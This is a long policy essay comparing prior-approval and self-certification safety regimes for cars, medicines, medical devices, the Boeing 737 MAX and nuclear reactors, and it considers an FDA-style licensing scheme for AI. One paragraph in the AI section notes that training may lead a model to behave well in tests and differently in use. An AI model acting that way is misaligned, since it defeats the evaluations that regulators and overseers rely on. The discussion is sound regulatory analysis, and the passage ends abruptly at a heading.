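Seat belts and air bags fall in the injury-reduction category. If each person saved lived another 40 years, Kahane's $544,000 per life would come to about $13,600 per year of life saved, well below the median for that category, though the two studies count costs differently. The same device can be much less cost-effective in another vehicle. Seat belts on school buses cost about $2.8m per year of life saved, according to a related study of 185 measures that the US think tank NCPA described.

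Tengs and colleagues' figures can help a government decide what to spend money on, but not whether to require approval first, because they count the cost of a measure and leave out the cost of the procedure that put it in place. A seat belt has the same price in their list whether its manufacturer certified it or an official approved it. The high cost of controlling toxic substances therefore isn't evidence against permits for chemical plants, and the low cost of medical measures isn't evidence for drug approval.

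### Mutual recognition and self-driving cars

The EU and US revived the question of whether their cars are equivalent in August 2025, when they said in a joint trade statement that they intended to accept each other's car standards. ETSC's briefing argues against this, mainly because the US has no requirements for protecting pedestrians, while the EU's rules also cover people outside the car.

Kahane's figures support that description of US priorities. Of the 613,501 people he counted as saved, 610,566 were inside cars and light trucks, and fewer than 3,000 were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), more than 7,000 pedestrians die each year in US crashes, and NHTSA estimated total crash deaths at 36,640 in 2025.

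ETSC's complaint is about what the standards require, and the EU could address it without keeping prior approval. It could let US manufacturers certify their own cars to EU standards, including the pedestrian rules. Alternatively, it could keep prior approval but accept US standards, with an official still checking each model. Accepting US cars as they are would waive both EU standards and prior approval. Australia's ESC rule is more cautious, since it recognises foreign requirements one standard at a time.

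Governments, including some that have long relied on self-certification, are moving towards prior approval for self-driving cars. The law already requires the driver of an ordinary car to have a licence, but when software does the driving, there may be no driver to license. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 therefore requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and California introduced permits for driverless cars in 2018. NHTSA, the US federal regulator, proposed a national programme for automated vehicles in December 2024, but participation would be voluntary.

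Old standards are an obstacle to new designs under either system. The ESC test, for example, involves turning a steering wheel by set amounts, which is hard to apply to a car without one. In April 2026 a proposal to amend the UN's ESC regulation addressed automated driving, alternatives to conventional steering and the test procedures, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R140* (2026). In the US, a manufacturer can't certify a car that fails to meet a standard and has to ask NHTSA for an exemption, so a design that the standards didn't foresee can need permission even under self-certification.

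## Medicines and medical devices: what prior approval has cost and prevented

A drug company must test a new medicine and get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it in the United States, whereas a car manufacturer can sell a new model without prior safety approval. The FDA's system is the standard example of *approval regulation*. Researchers have also measured its effects better than those of any other permission regime, because its rules have changed over time and its requirements vary by product.

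### How a medicine reaches the market

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe the path a new drug takes:

1. The company tests the molecule on animals and registers it with the FDA as an "investigational" drug before giving it to people.
2. Phase I trials check for toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials check in patients whether the drug is safe and whether it works.
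3. The company submits a very large file of results and manufacturing data.
4. The FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug, normally within ten months, or six for drugs that meet an urgent need.
5. After approval, the FDA can demand more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market, and it collects reports of side effects.

Most of the cost comes from the experiments in steps 1 and 2, not from the FDA's decision. But companies run so many experiments because of that decision, since the FDA usually wants more evidence than they would gather for themselves. Companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency because they have new drugs in development.

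Congress built this system in stages. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs only after they had gone on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse. In 1962 it also required proof that the drug works and extended the time limit to 180 days.

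The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster, one of the few cases in which the harm prevented by a refusal is documented. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, turned down the application to sell thalidomide in the US. Other countries allowed it, and thousands of children there were born with severe defects. *Certified Safe* reports 17 such births in the US.

### How devices reach the market

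Medical devices range from tubing to pacemakers, and the FDA sets different requirements for each class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) reports average costs from a survey of 204 firms, most of them young.

| Class | Risk | What the maker must do before sale | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Usually just register its facility | Not given |
| II | Moderate | Usually show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale | $24m and a ten-month delay |
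| III | High, or markedly new | Usually win full approval with clinical evidence | $75m |

Most Class I devices need no prior consent, while Class II and Class III devices need it on terms that differ by class. The classes resemble the range Biber and Ruhl describe, from general to specific permits.

Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied 30 years of FDA data and found that a novel device spends about 34% longer in approval than the first device to follow it, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Stern estimated that this delay costs the pioneer about 7% of the revenue it can expect over the product's life, and found that small firms were less likely to go first.

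### What faster drug review gained and lost

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no deadlines for deciding on new drugs. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies help pay for review and the FDA commits to meeting deadlines. The law changed how long review took but kept the required trials and the FDA's power to reject drugs, so it offers a way to measure the harm caused by delay.

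Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, combined data on drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals. They estimated that the law that sped up drug review was worth $7bn to $11bn to drug companies and $7bn to $20bn to consumers. The total, $14bn to $31bn, was equivalent by their conversion to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that at most 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the law and that were later withdrawn for safety reasons. They called this an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to the law and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

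The estimated gain in life-years is less reliable than it appears. Both ends of the range are the money gained divided by $100,000, so they include company profits and do not come from counting patients. At $300,000 per life-year, a value also considered in the study, the same money equals about 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the low end is smaller than the estimated loss.

The bigger problem is the estimate of harm from withdrawn drugs. One of them was Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004 and that raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to it, using the FDA's database of reported side effects, but doctors and patients never report most side effects. David Graham, an FDA drug safety scientist, and his colleagues instead compared the medical records of Vioxx users and users of similar painkillers at a Californian health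 provider. They estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks across the US, 44% of them fatal, which implies roughly 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. At the 16.2 years of life per death that Philipson and colleagues assumed, the deaths from Vioxx alone amount to 627,000 to 998,000 lost life-years, at least twice the largest estimate of the life-years gained from faster review.

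Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the output of a model with many assumptions. No one knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. If it would not have, the deaths are evidence against the FDA's judgement but not against the speed of its decision. So these figures can't settle whether the 1992 law did more good than harm. They do show how far the harm from one wrong approval of a popular drug can outweigh the benefit of years of faster decisions.

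### Approvals just before a deadline

A more direct test looks at decisions the FDA made under time pressure. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, published such a test in 2008 with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadline with other drugs, and counted how many later left the market or received a "black box", the most serious warning on a US drug label. The FDA found errors in their data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

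That is about 13 drugs against 11, so a few coding decisions matter a great deal. Carpenter admitted missing "four or five" black box warnings and said the FDA had missed many too. According to CTV News, the FDA's own count showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near a deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis over a longer period and with more kinds of safety problem. Decisions piled up just before deadlines, and drugs approved in those weeks again had more safety problems afterward. The researchers also looked at the FDA's advisory committees and suggested that the problems may arise because hurried officials skimp on the final discussion of labels and of how to manage a drug's risks. In reply, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli,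 in *Time Enough for Safety*, said the data still contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting both, they found no robust or significant link between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and both sides had an interest in the result.

Difficult drugs probably take longer to review, which would make them more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause trouble later. That could produce the pattern even if deadlines did no harm, so the case against deadlines is plausible but unproven. Carpenter and colleagues also note that deadlines may be worth having overall if they get enough good drugs to patients sooner.

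### Devices that reached Europe first

Researchers can directly compare how the EU and the US approve medical devices. In the 2000s, the EU let many high-risk devices on to the market with less clinical evidence than the FDA required. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) covers new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *Regulatory Approvals of Medical Devices in the EU vs the US*, the study included devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010 and tracked safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

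Cardiac Interventions Today (2016) reports that 62 of 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%) later had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of 77 approved first in the US (14%). After adjustment for differences between the groups, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in the EU (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

The study counted alerts and recalls rather than injuries, and it did not count what patients gained from getting devices earlier. The groups may also differ in ways the adjustment missed. The EU-first group includes 103 devices that US regulators had not approved at all, and a manufacturer with a doubtful device has good reason to try the easier regulator first. If manufacturers did this, part of the gap reflects how they chose between regulators, though strict US review would still have kept some bad devices from American patients.

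Evidence from the stricter US system is also useful in other countries. One of the study's researchers told TCTMD, a cardiology news service, that European doctors seemed to be waiting for US trial results before recommending a device. Such results were often hard to find, because companies published results for only 37 of the 75 devices that the researchers classed as major innovations.

### What happened when the FDA asked for less

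Rogers comes closest to testing prior approval itself, by comparing types of device before and after the FDA moved them to a lower class, and against similar types that it left alone. A move from Class III to Class II lowers the proof required but keeps the need for the FDA's consent. A move from Class II to Class I usually removes that need. Firms found the moves hard to predict. The FDA took nearly a decade to move daily-wear soft contact lenses to Class II, finishing in 1994.

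| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | More than doubled | Up 62%, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | Up 600% in FDA submissions | Up 72% in patent filings |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No consistent change | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

The 600% rise is from a base of only one new firm per device type every ten years. The figures for moves from Class III to II come from just 12 device types, and the price figures for moves to Class I come from 15. The fall in prices was less than half as large when human coders, rather than an AI model, matched devices to procedures.

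Surprisingly, devices apparently got safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them. Rogers attributes this to liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many Class II manufacturers a defence against lawsuits, which they lost when their devices moved to Class I. As Shavell's model would predict, the safety gains were concentrated among larger firms, which have more to lose in court. Small firms were more likely to go bankrupt when sued over devices. Rogers also checked a group of devices that lost FDA review in 2015 but had no such legal protection to lose, and found no measurable change in their safety.

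A permission requirement may therefore weaken another safeguard, legal liability. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that full FDA approval of a Class III device blocks many claims under state law, and this is still the law. A legislature can avoid the problem by specifying that approval is no defence in court. Rogers also suggests requiring small firms to carry insurance, so that an insurer who stands to lose money checks their safety.

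In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution raised a serious doubt about an earlier draft of Rogers's paper. The safety results depend on an FDA database that gradually took in more kinds of report during the 1990s and included manufacturers' reports only from 1996. Many of the moves to Class I came soon after, in 1998, and Fiedler points out that the earlier counts are too low to show whether the two groups of devices were following the same trend. Rogers's 2025 version adds the share of all reports that are serious, which should be less sensitive to the growth in reporting, but any difference in how reporting grew for the two groups could still distort it.

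Fiedler also doubts that the results extend to other Class III devices, because the FDA chooses to move the ones it thinks are safe enough. Rogers accepts this limit and finds that the effect depends on the age of the device type. Moves from Class III to II tended to reduce the share of reports that were serious once a device type was about 30 years old, and moves from II to I did so once it was about 63. Outcomes for newer types could get worse, and even the average move from III to II came with a possible rise in hospitalisations. Review seems to be most useful when nobody yet knows how a device fails.

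Other evidence on devices is thinner. According to *Medical Device Regulation*, a commentary in *PLoS Medicine*, 78% of the devices in the FDA's most serious recalls over five years had not been classed as high risk, or were exempt from review. This may only be because most devices are in the lower classes, since the figure doesn't measure the recall rate per device. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* found conflicting results in studies comparing recall rates between Class II clearance and full approval. Full approval doesn't guarantee safety. Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, had full approval, and women later reported bleeding, pain and perforation, according to *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*.

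### A control in the same field: child-resistant packaging

Young children used to die fairly often from swallowing adults' medicines at home. The FDA's trials could not prevent this, because the drugs were safe for their intended patients. The US Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 led to rules requiring containers that most small children cannot open. A package must pass a performance test in which panels of children try to open it, and adults must still be able to open it.

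In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated that the packaging cut prescription-drug deaths among children under five by up to 45%, or about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. His model allowed for the long-term decline in accidents and for changes in how many drugs people took. In a 2002 study of aspirin, he estimated a 34% reduction, or about 90 deaths between 1973 and 1990. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how death rates would have changed without the packaging. Every US state got it at the same time, so he had no group of children without it for comparison.

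At about 70 years of life per child, the 460 deaths come to some 32,000 life-years. This total is not directly comparable with the figures for drug review. The caps deal with one hazard that everybody already understood, and their benefit shows up in death records. Drug reviewers look for hazards that nobody has identified yet, and when they succeed, the harm never happens. Unlike the caps, review also produces evidence that doctors use for as long as they prescribe the drug, such as the right dose and which patients should avoid it.

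### Copying the regime for AI

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the US Congress that it should consider an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI, and US officials made a similar comparison in 2026. *Certified Safe* works the idea out in detail, though it takes most of its design from aircraft certification. It would cover any model whose training uses more computing power than a set threshold:

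1. Before training, the developer describes the model, the schedule and the capabilities it expects. The regulator checks the safety and security measures and authorises training.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides agree a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
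4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating the conditions of lawful release and the safeguards the developer must maintain afterwards.

The technical controls are conditions of consent at steps 1 and 4. The scheme starts earlier than drug review because a finished model, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, can do harm even if nobody sells it. A thief can copy its weights, or its developer can use it internally without telling anyone.

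Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons for thinking that drug-style approval is a weak fit for AI, at least for now. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from thousands of patients all concern the same thing, whereas developers and their customers keep training AI models further or connecting them to new tools. Each change can alter the risk, and a regulator would have to decide which changes require fresh approval. The firms using a model may also not be the ones that built it, and may know much less about how it works.

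Uncertainty about harm is a deeper problem. Drug reviewers know where to look for damage, such as the liver, and a large enough trial gives them a usable estimate of how often it occurs. Nobody has such an estimate for an AI catastrophe. Testers can attack a model and record what goes wrong, but they mainly find the failures they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a bad enough fall in house prices. Training may also lead a model to behave well in tests and differently in use, a problem that drug trials don't have.

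Finally, a dangerous AI model released in one country can do damage in others, whereas a bad pill harms the person who takes it. A strict national regime may therefore achieve little if developers can work elsewhere. Unapproved models would also be harder to detect, because AI has no equivalent of the doctors, pharmacists and insurers who help to keep unapproved drugs off the market. The best substitute may be monitoring computing power, since very large training runs need data centres whose owners could report them. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its demands once a drug is on sale. It required 85 further studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later companies had completed only 26.

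These objections don't all count against prior approval. The difficulty of testing would affect a self-certified standard almost as much, because a developer can't honestly declare that its model meets a requirement nobody knows how to test. Defining the product is more specifically a problem for prior approval, because regulators have to specify what they are approving. The risk of spreading is partly an argument for prior approval. Inspectors can recall a medicine by collecting it, as they did in 1937, but they can't collect a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

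*Certified Safe* accepts much of the criticism. It lists obstacles including secret or internal use of unapproved models, incomplete requirements, unreliable experiments, a computing threshold that may catch harmless models, and the burden on American developers. Its most urgent recommendations are better evaluations, early work on what a model must show before release, and better tracking of computing power. Carpenter and Ezell would start in much the same place. They want regulators to learn first from lighter rules, such as registration and the reporting of test results and incidents, and they expect standard evaluation methods to take years to develop. They do not rule out approval later. Drug law took more than half a century to move from giving regulators recall power to requiring proof of effectiveness.

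That history also contains the best argument against waiting. Congress tightened the law after the 1937 poisonings and again after thalidomide. People died before each change, but the country could recover and legislate. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI harms might be hard to recover from and could justify strict rules from the start. Supporters of prior approval have to show that such harms are likely enough to justify vetoes based on immature tests, while critics have to show that lighter rules would reveal the danger in time to act on it.

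## Aircraft: certification that relied on the manufacturer's own engineers

A new airliner needs prior approval, as a new medicine does, but in the United States the manufacturer's own employees do much of the approving. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issues a *type certificate* for the design. Each aircraft built to that design also needs an *airworthiness certificate* before it can enter service.

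An aircraft manufacturer must show that its design meets the FAA's rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Under *delegation*, the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees, still paid by the company, to make those findings on its behalf. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years and set up the present programme in 2005. The agency meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. In practice it delegated far more, and in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

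The FAA also delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### A safety feature that relied on one sensor

The MAX is an update of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it handle poorly as it approached a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. FAA rules require smooth handling on the approach to a stall. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but chose software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

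MCAS was itself a technical control, but it was weak because it used only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots cut its power with two switches. Boeing assumed that pilots would react in time, so it gave this fault a hazard rating too low to require a second sensor. FAA guidance allows pilots four seconds to react. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic".

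Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on a refuelling tanker it built for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. In March 2016, Boeing instead extended the MAX's version to lower speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

### What the FAA was told

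Boeing did not hide MCAS from the FAA. The company told the House committee that its employees had mentioned the system by name to regulators many times and had described it as new. It also said it had reported the system's wider speed range and that FAA staff had observed the stronger version in flight tests.

The committee's case is about how Boeing described MCAS and what it left out. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older feature called speed trim. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing did not update some certification documents after the 2016 redesign, and one hazard table still used the earlier limits on MCAS's power. Boeing has found no record of giving the FAA the ten-second test result, which no rule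 required it to share. In 2015 another authorised employee asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS. The committee found no sign that the question reached the FAA.

On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

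Delegation explains only part of this. The FAA kept final approval of two safety analyses covering MCAS until December 2016 and January 2017, when it passed that approval to Boeing, so its engineers had most of a year to ask about the redesign. A panel of aviation authorities that later reviewed the certification concluded that information about MCAS had reached separate FAA groups in fragments. It thought that with the full details the FAA would probably have opened a formal review, documented in an "issue paper", and found the danger. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 issue papers for the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

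After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed the certification and found no breach of the rules. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general also concluded that both had followed the established process, and that the process had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. This reflects worse on the permission regime than cheating would have, because stricter enforcement of the same rules would not have helped.

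### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to use the cut-off switches, and they landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log did not mention the switches. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

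The FAA could have grounded the aircraft between the crashes but did not. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser, in a directive that did not mention MCAS. In December its analysts estimated that, even with the reminder, an unrepaired fleet of 4,800 aircraft would suffer more than 15 further fatal crashes over 30 years. The FAA expected a software fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the meantime.

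The FAA's decision looks less reckless if the forecast is scaled down to the months before the fix. The forecast was 15 crashes over 144,000 aircraft-years, or one per 9,600. The 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would fly about 226 aircraft-years in seven months, which gives roughly a 2% chance of a crash in that time. But the forecast assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. If one in ten did, the chance would rise above 20%. Of Lion Air's two crews, one had crashed and the other had landed only with a third pilot's help. By this crude arithmetic, the FAA's decision depended heavily on the same assumption about pilots that Boeing had made when it designed MCAS.

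Ethiopia grounded the MAX on the day of the second crash, and China did so the day after (Fehrm, 2020, *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*). The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after the EU and Canada, and lifted the order 20 months later.

Three things went wrong, and each has a different remedy. The control failed because it relied on one sensor. The permission failed because the FAA approved a system it did not understand. The FAA's recall power stopped the deaths once the agency used it, but it should have done so after the first crash.

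### The fixes

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* describes most of the required changes. Aviation Today (2020) and SlashGear's *Boeing 737 MAX Now Cleared For Flight With These FAA Safety Changes* explain the new software, and the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* covers the training. AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2020) and the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) describe changes to how the FAA reviewed the work.

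| Fix | Changes |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree | Aircraft |
| MCAS moves the nose down once, not repeatedly | Aircraft |
| A working alert tells pilots when the sensors disagree | Aircraft |
| Wires that control the stabiliser follow a safer route | Aircraft |
| Airlines test the sensors and make a check flight before each aircraft returns | Procedure (maintenance) |
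| Pilots train for MCAS failures in a simulator | Procedure (flying) |
| FAA staff approve every design change themselves | Procedure (approval) |
| Experts with no part in the original certification review the fixes | Procedure (approval) |

The first two changes would probably have prevented both crashes, regardless of who signed the certificate. The alert was already part of the approved design, but Boeing knew that it did not work on most of the MAX aircraft it had delivered. An approval process can confirm that a design includes a safeguard without confirming that the safeguard works on the aircraft delivered.

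### The 2020 law and Boeing's return to certifying

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command, and requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. It also adds requirements for safety assessments and for studying how crews respond to faults. In October 2026, the MAX 10, the largest MAX, became the first airliner certified under the full law, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). Under deadlines set by its approval, every existing MAX must have a further safeguard against false sensor readings and a way for pilots to silence mistaken stall and overspeed warnings by October 2029.

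The Department of Transportation OIG still lists as open two of its 14 recommendations for repairing the process. One is for the FAA to update its rule for adding new technology to old designs such as the 737.

Meanwhile the FAA has returned part of Boeing's authority. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. The FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could issue some of them again from September 2025, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA (2026) reported that its findings on production quality were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, and it let Boeing issue them all from 20 July 2026. This was a sensible experiment, and rare among the regimes described so far, but Boeing knew who was issuing certificates each week, and the FAA published no figures with the announcement. The experiment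 also tested only the final check on each aircraft. As Airways notes, the decision does not concern the approval of designs, the stage at which the problems with MCAS were missed.

### Two warning systems that worked

Two other airliner safety devices have a much better record. They are designed to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft hits a mountain or another aircraft because nobody on board has noticed it.

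The FAA required terrain warning systems on large airliners after a jet hit a Virginia mountain in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. These early systems measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so they gave little notice of steep ground ahead. When an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the alarm sounded only seconds before the impact, and 159 people died. Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, so they can warn much earlier. The FAA required these in 2000, with a deadline of 2005 for existing aircraft. No passenger on a large US airliner has died in this kind of crash since Cali, but a cargo jet with the newer equipment and out-of-date software crashed on approach to Birmingham, Alabama, in 2013, killing both pilots.

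Collision avoidance systems exchange radio signals with nearby aircraft, work out whether two are on course to collide, and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. Mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 144 and 82 people. Congress then required the system on airliners with more than 30 seats, and airlines finished fitting it in 1993. No one on a large US airliner died in a mid-air collision after Cerritos until January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67. They were about 300 feet up, and the system is designed not to give instructions to climb or descend that close to the ground. The system also depends on crews obeying it. In 2002, 71 people died in a collision over southern Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead.

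The devices probably don't account for all of the improvement, because air traffic control and navigation also improved over the same decades, and governments tend to act after unusually bad accidents, when some improvement is likely anyway. Accident counts also don't show whether either device was worth its price. Still, a gap of almost 40 years between deadly collisions is hard to explain by luck alone.

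Both devices are compulsory, so they also depend on a regulator. They differ from MCAS in how they fail. A false terrain warning usually leads to a needless climb, because the pilots are still flying the aircraft. MCAS responded to a false reading by moving the aircraft itself, and the pilots had to work out why.

### When the applicant knows more than the reviewer

Boeing will always know more about a Boeing aircraft than the FAA does. Shavell counted superior knowledge as a reason to rely on liability instead of regulation, but no later payment can make up for the deaths in two crashes. Prior approval helps in such a case only if the reviewer learns what the applicant knows, and the MAX certification suggests where that can fail. Boeing had no duty to report an alarming test result. It strengthened MCAS after completing part of the safety analysis and was not required to reopen that work.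 The staff meant to represent the FAA also had careers at Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure".

Replacing them with government employees would solve only the last of these problems. FAA managers have also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on lightning protection for the 787. Government testers of AI models face a similar difficulty because they rely on developers for access and staff, and outside auditors of AI firms may face it too.

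The main argument for delegation is that the FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and manufacturers' staff know the products best. Aviation regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons. Commercial flying also became much safer while delegation grew. The FAA calculated in 2018 that US deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years, and US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

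That record is good evidence that delegation is compatible with safety, but weaker evidence that delegation causes it, because the same years brought better terrain warnings and many other safety improvements. The record also leaves out the two MAX crashes, because both aircraft belonged to foreign airlines. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, an FAA chief was still citing the figure of one death in ten years.

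Staffing is the stronger argument for delegation, but the regulator also needs staff to supervise the delegated work. Unions representing FAA staff warned in 2015 that the agency lacked the people to oversee the company employees it already relied on. Delegation saves the regulator work only if most of what it hands over is routine, and someone who understands the design has to decide what is routine. For MCAS, Boeing in effect made that decision when it described the system as an addition to speed trim.

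## Nuclear power: licensing and engineered barriers in one system

Nuclear power relies heavily on both technical controls and permission requirements, and some proposals for licensing AI cite it as a model. A US reactor must have several physical barriers against the release of radioactive material. Its owner also needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to build it and again to run it. Researchers have tried to estimate how much of the high cost of US reactors comes from these safety requirements.

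### The barriers and the licences

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments are intensely radioactive and go on giving off heat after the reaction stops, so the fuel needs cooling long after shutdown. Most US reactors have four protections:

- Fuel cladding, the sealed metal tubes that hold the uranium and trap the fragments.
- The reactor vessel, a thick steel tank that holds the fuel and its cooling water under pressure.
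- Containment, an airtight steel and concrete building around the vessel, which also shields it from outside impacts.
- Backup cooling, which supplies water if the normal flow fails. It protects the other three, because overheated cladding bursts and molten fuel can break through the vessel.

Some newer designs have *passive cooling*, which relies on natural processes such as rising warm air, so operators have less to do in an emergency. In the Xe-100, a small gas-cooled reactor, ceramic coatings around each grain of fuel provide much of the containment that a conventional reactor gets from its containment building.

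The NRC offers several licensing routes. In the traditional one, the owner gets a construction permit and later applies for an operating licence. Since 1989 the NRC has also been able to certify a design for repeated use, approve a site in advance, and issue a combined licence to build and operate. In March 2026 it added a route that suits any type of reactor and relies more on estimates of risk. Under an arrangement much like self-certification, owners can make some changes to a licensed plant without asking the NRC, provided the changes raise the chance or consequences of an accident no more than minimally.

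### Three Mile Island

The NRC licensed the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, to operate in February 1978. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, but the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room misled the operators into thinking the valve had closed. Backup cooling started as designed, but the operators, who believed the system held too much water, reduced the flow. About half the fuel melted.

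At Three Mile Island, the fuel cladding failed, but the reactor vessel held even though about 20 tonnes of molten material reached the bottom. Burning hydrogen briefly raised the pressure inside the containment building to about half its design limit, and the building also held. Some radioactive gas escaped, largely because pumps had moved contaminated water into a neighbouring building. The NRC estimated that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

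The operating licence did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and operators there had also cut back the cooling water, but nobody clearly warned the Pennsylvania crew. As with the 737 MAX, knowledge of the problem did not reach the people who needed it.

The licensing system did, however, ensure that the plant had a containment, since it could not have been licensed without one. A compulsory standard backed by inspections might have achieved the same, and the accident can't show which would work better. Containment does not always work. At Fukushima in 2011, three licensed Japanese reactors lost their cooling for much longer, and radioactive material escaped from their containments.

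### Why American reactors became so expensive

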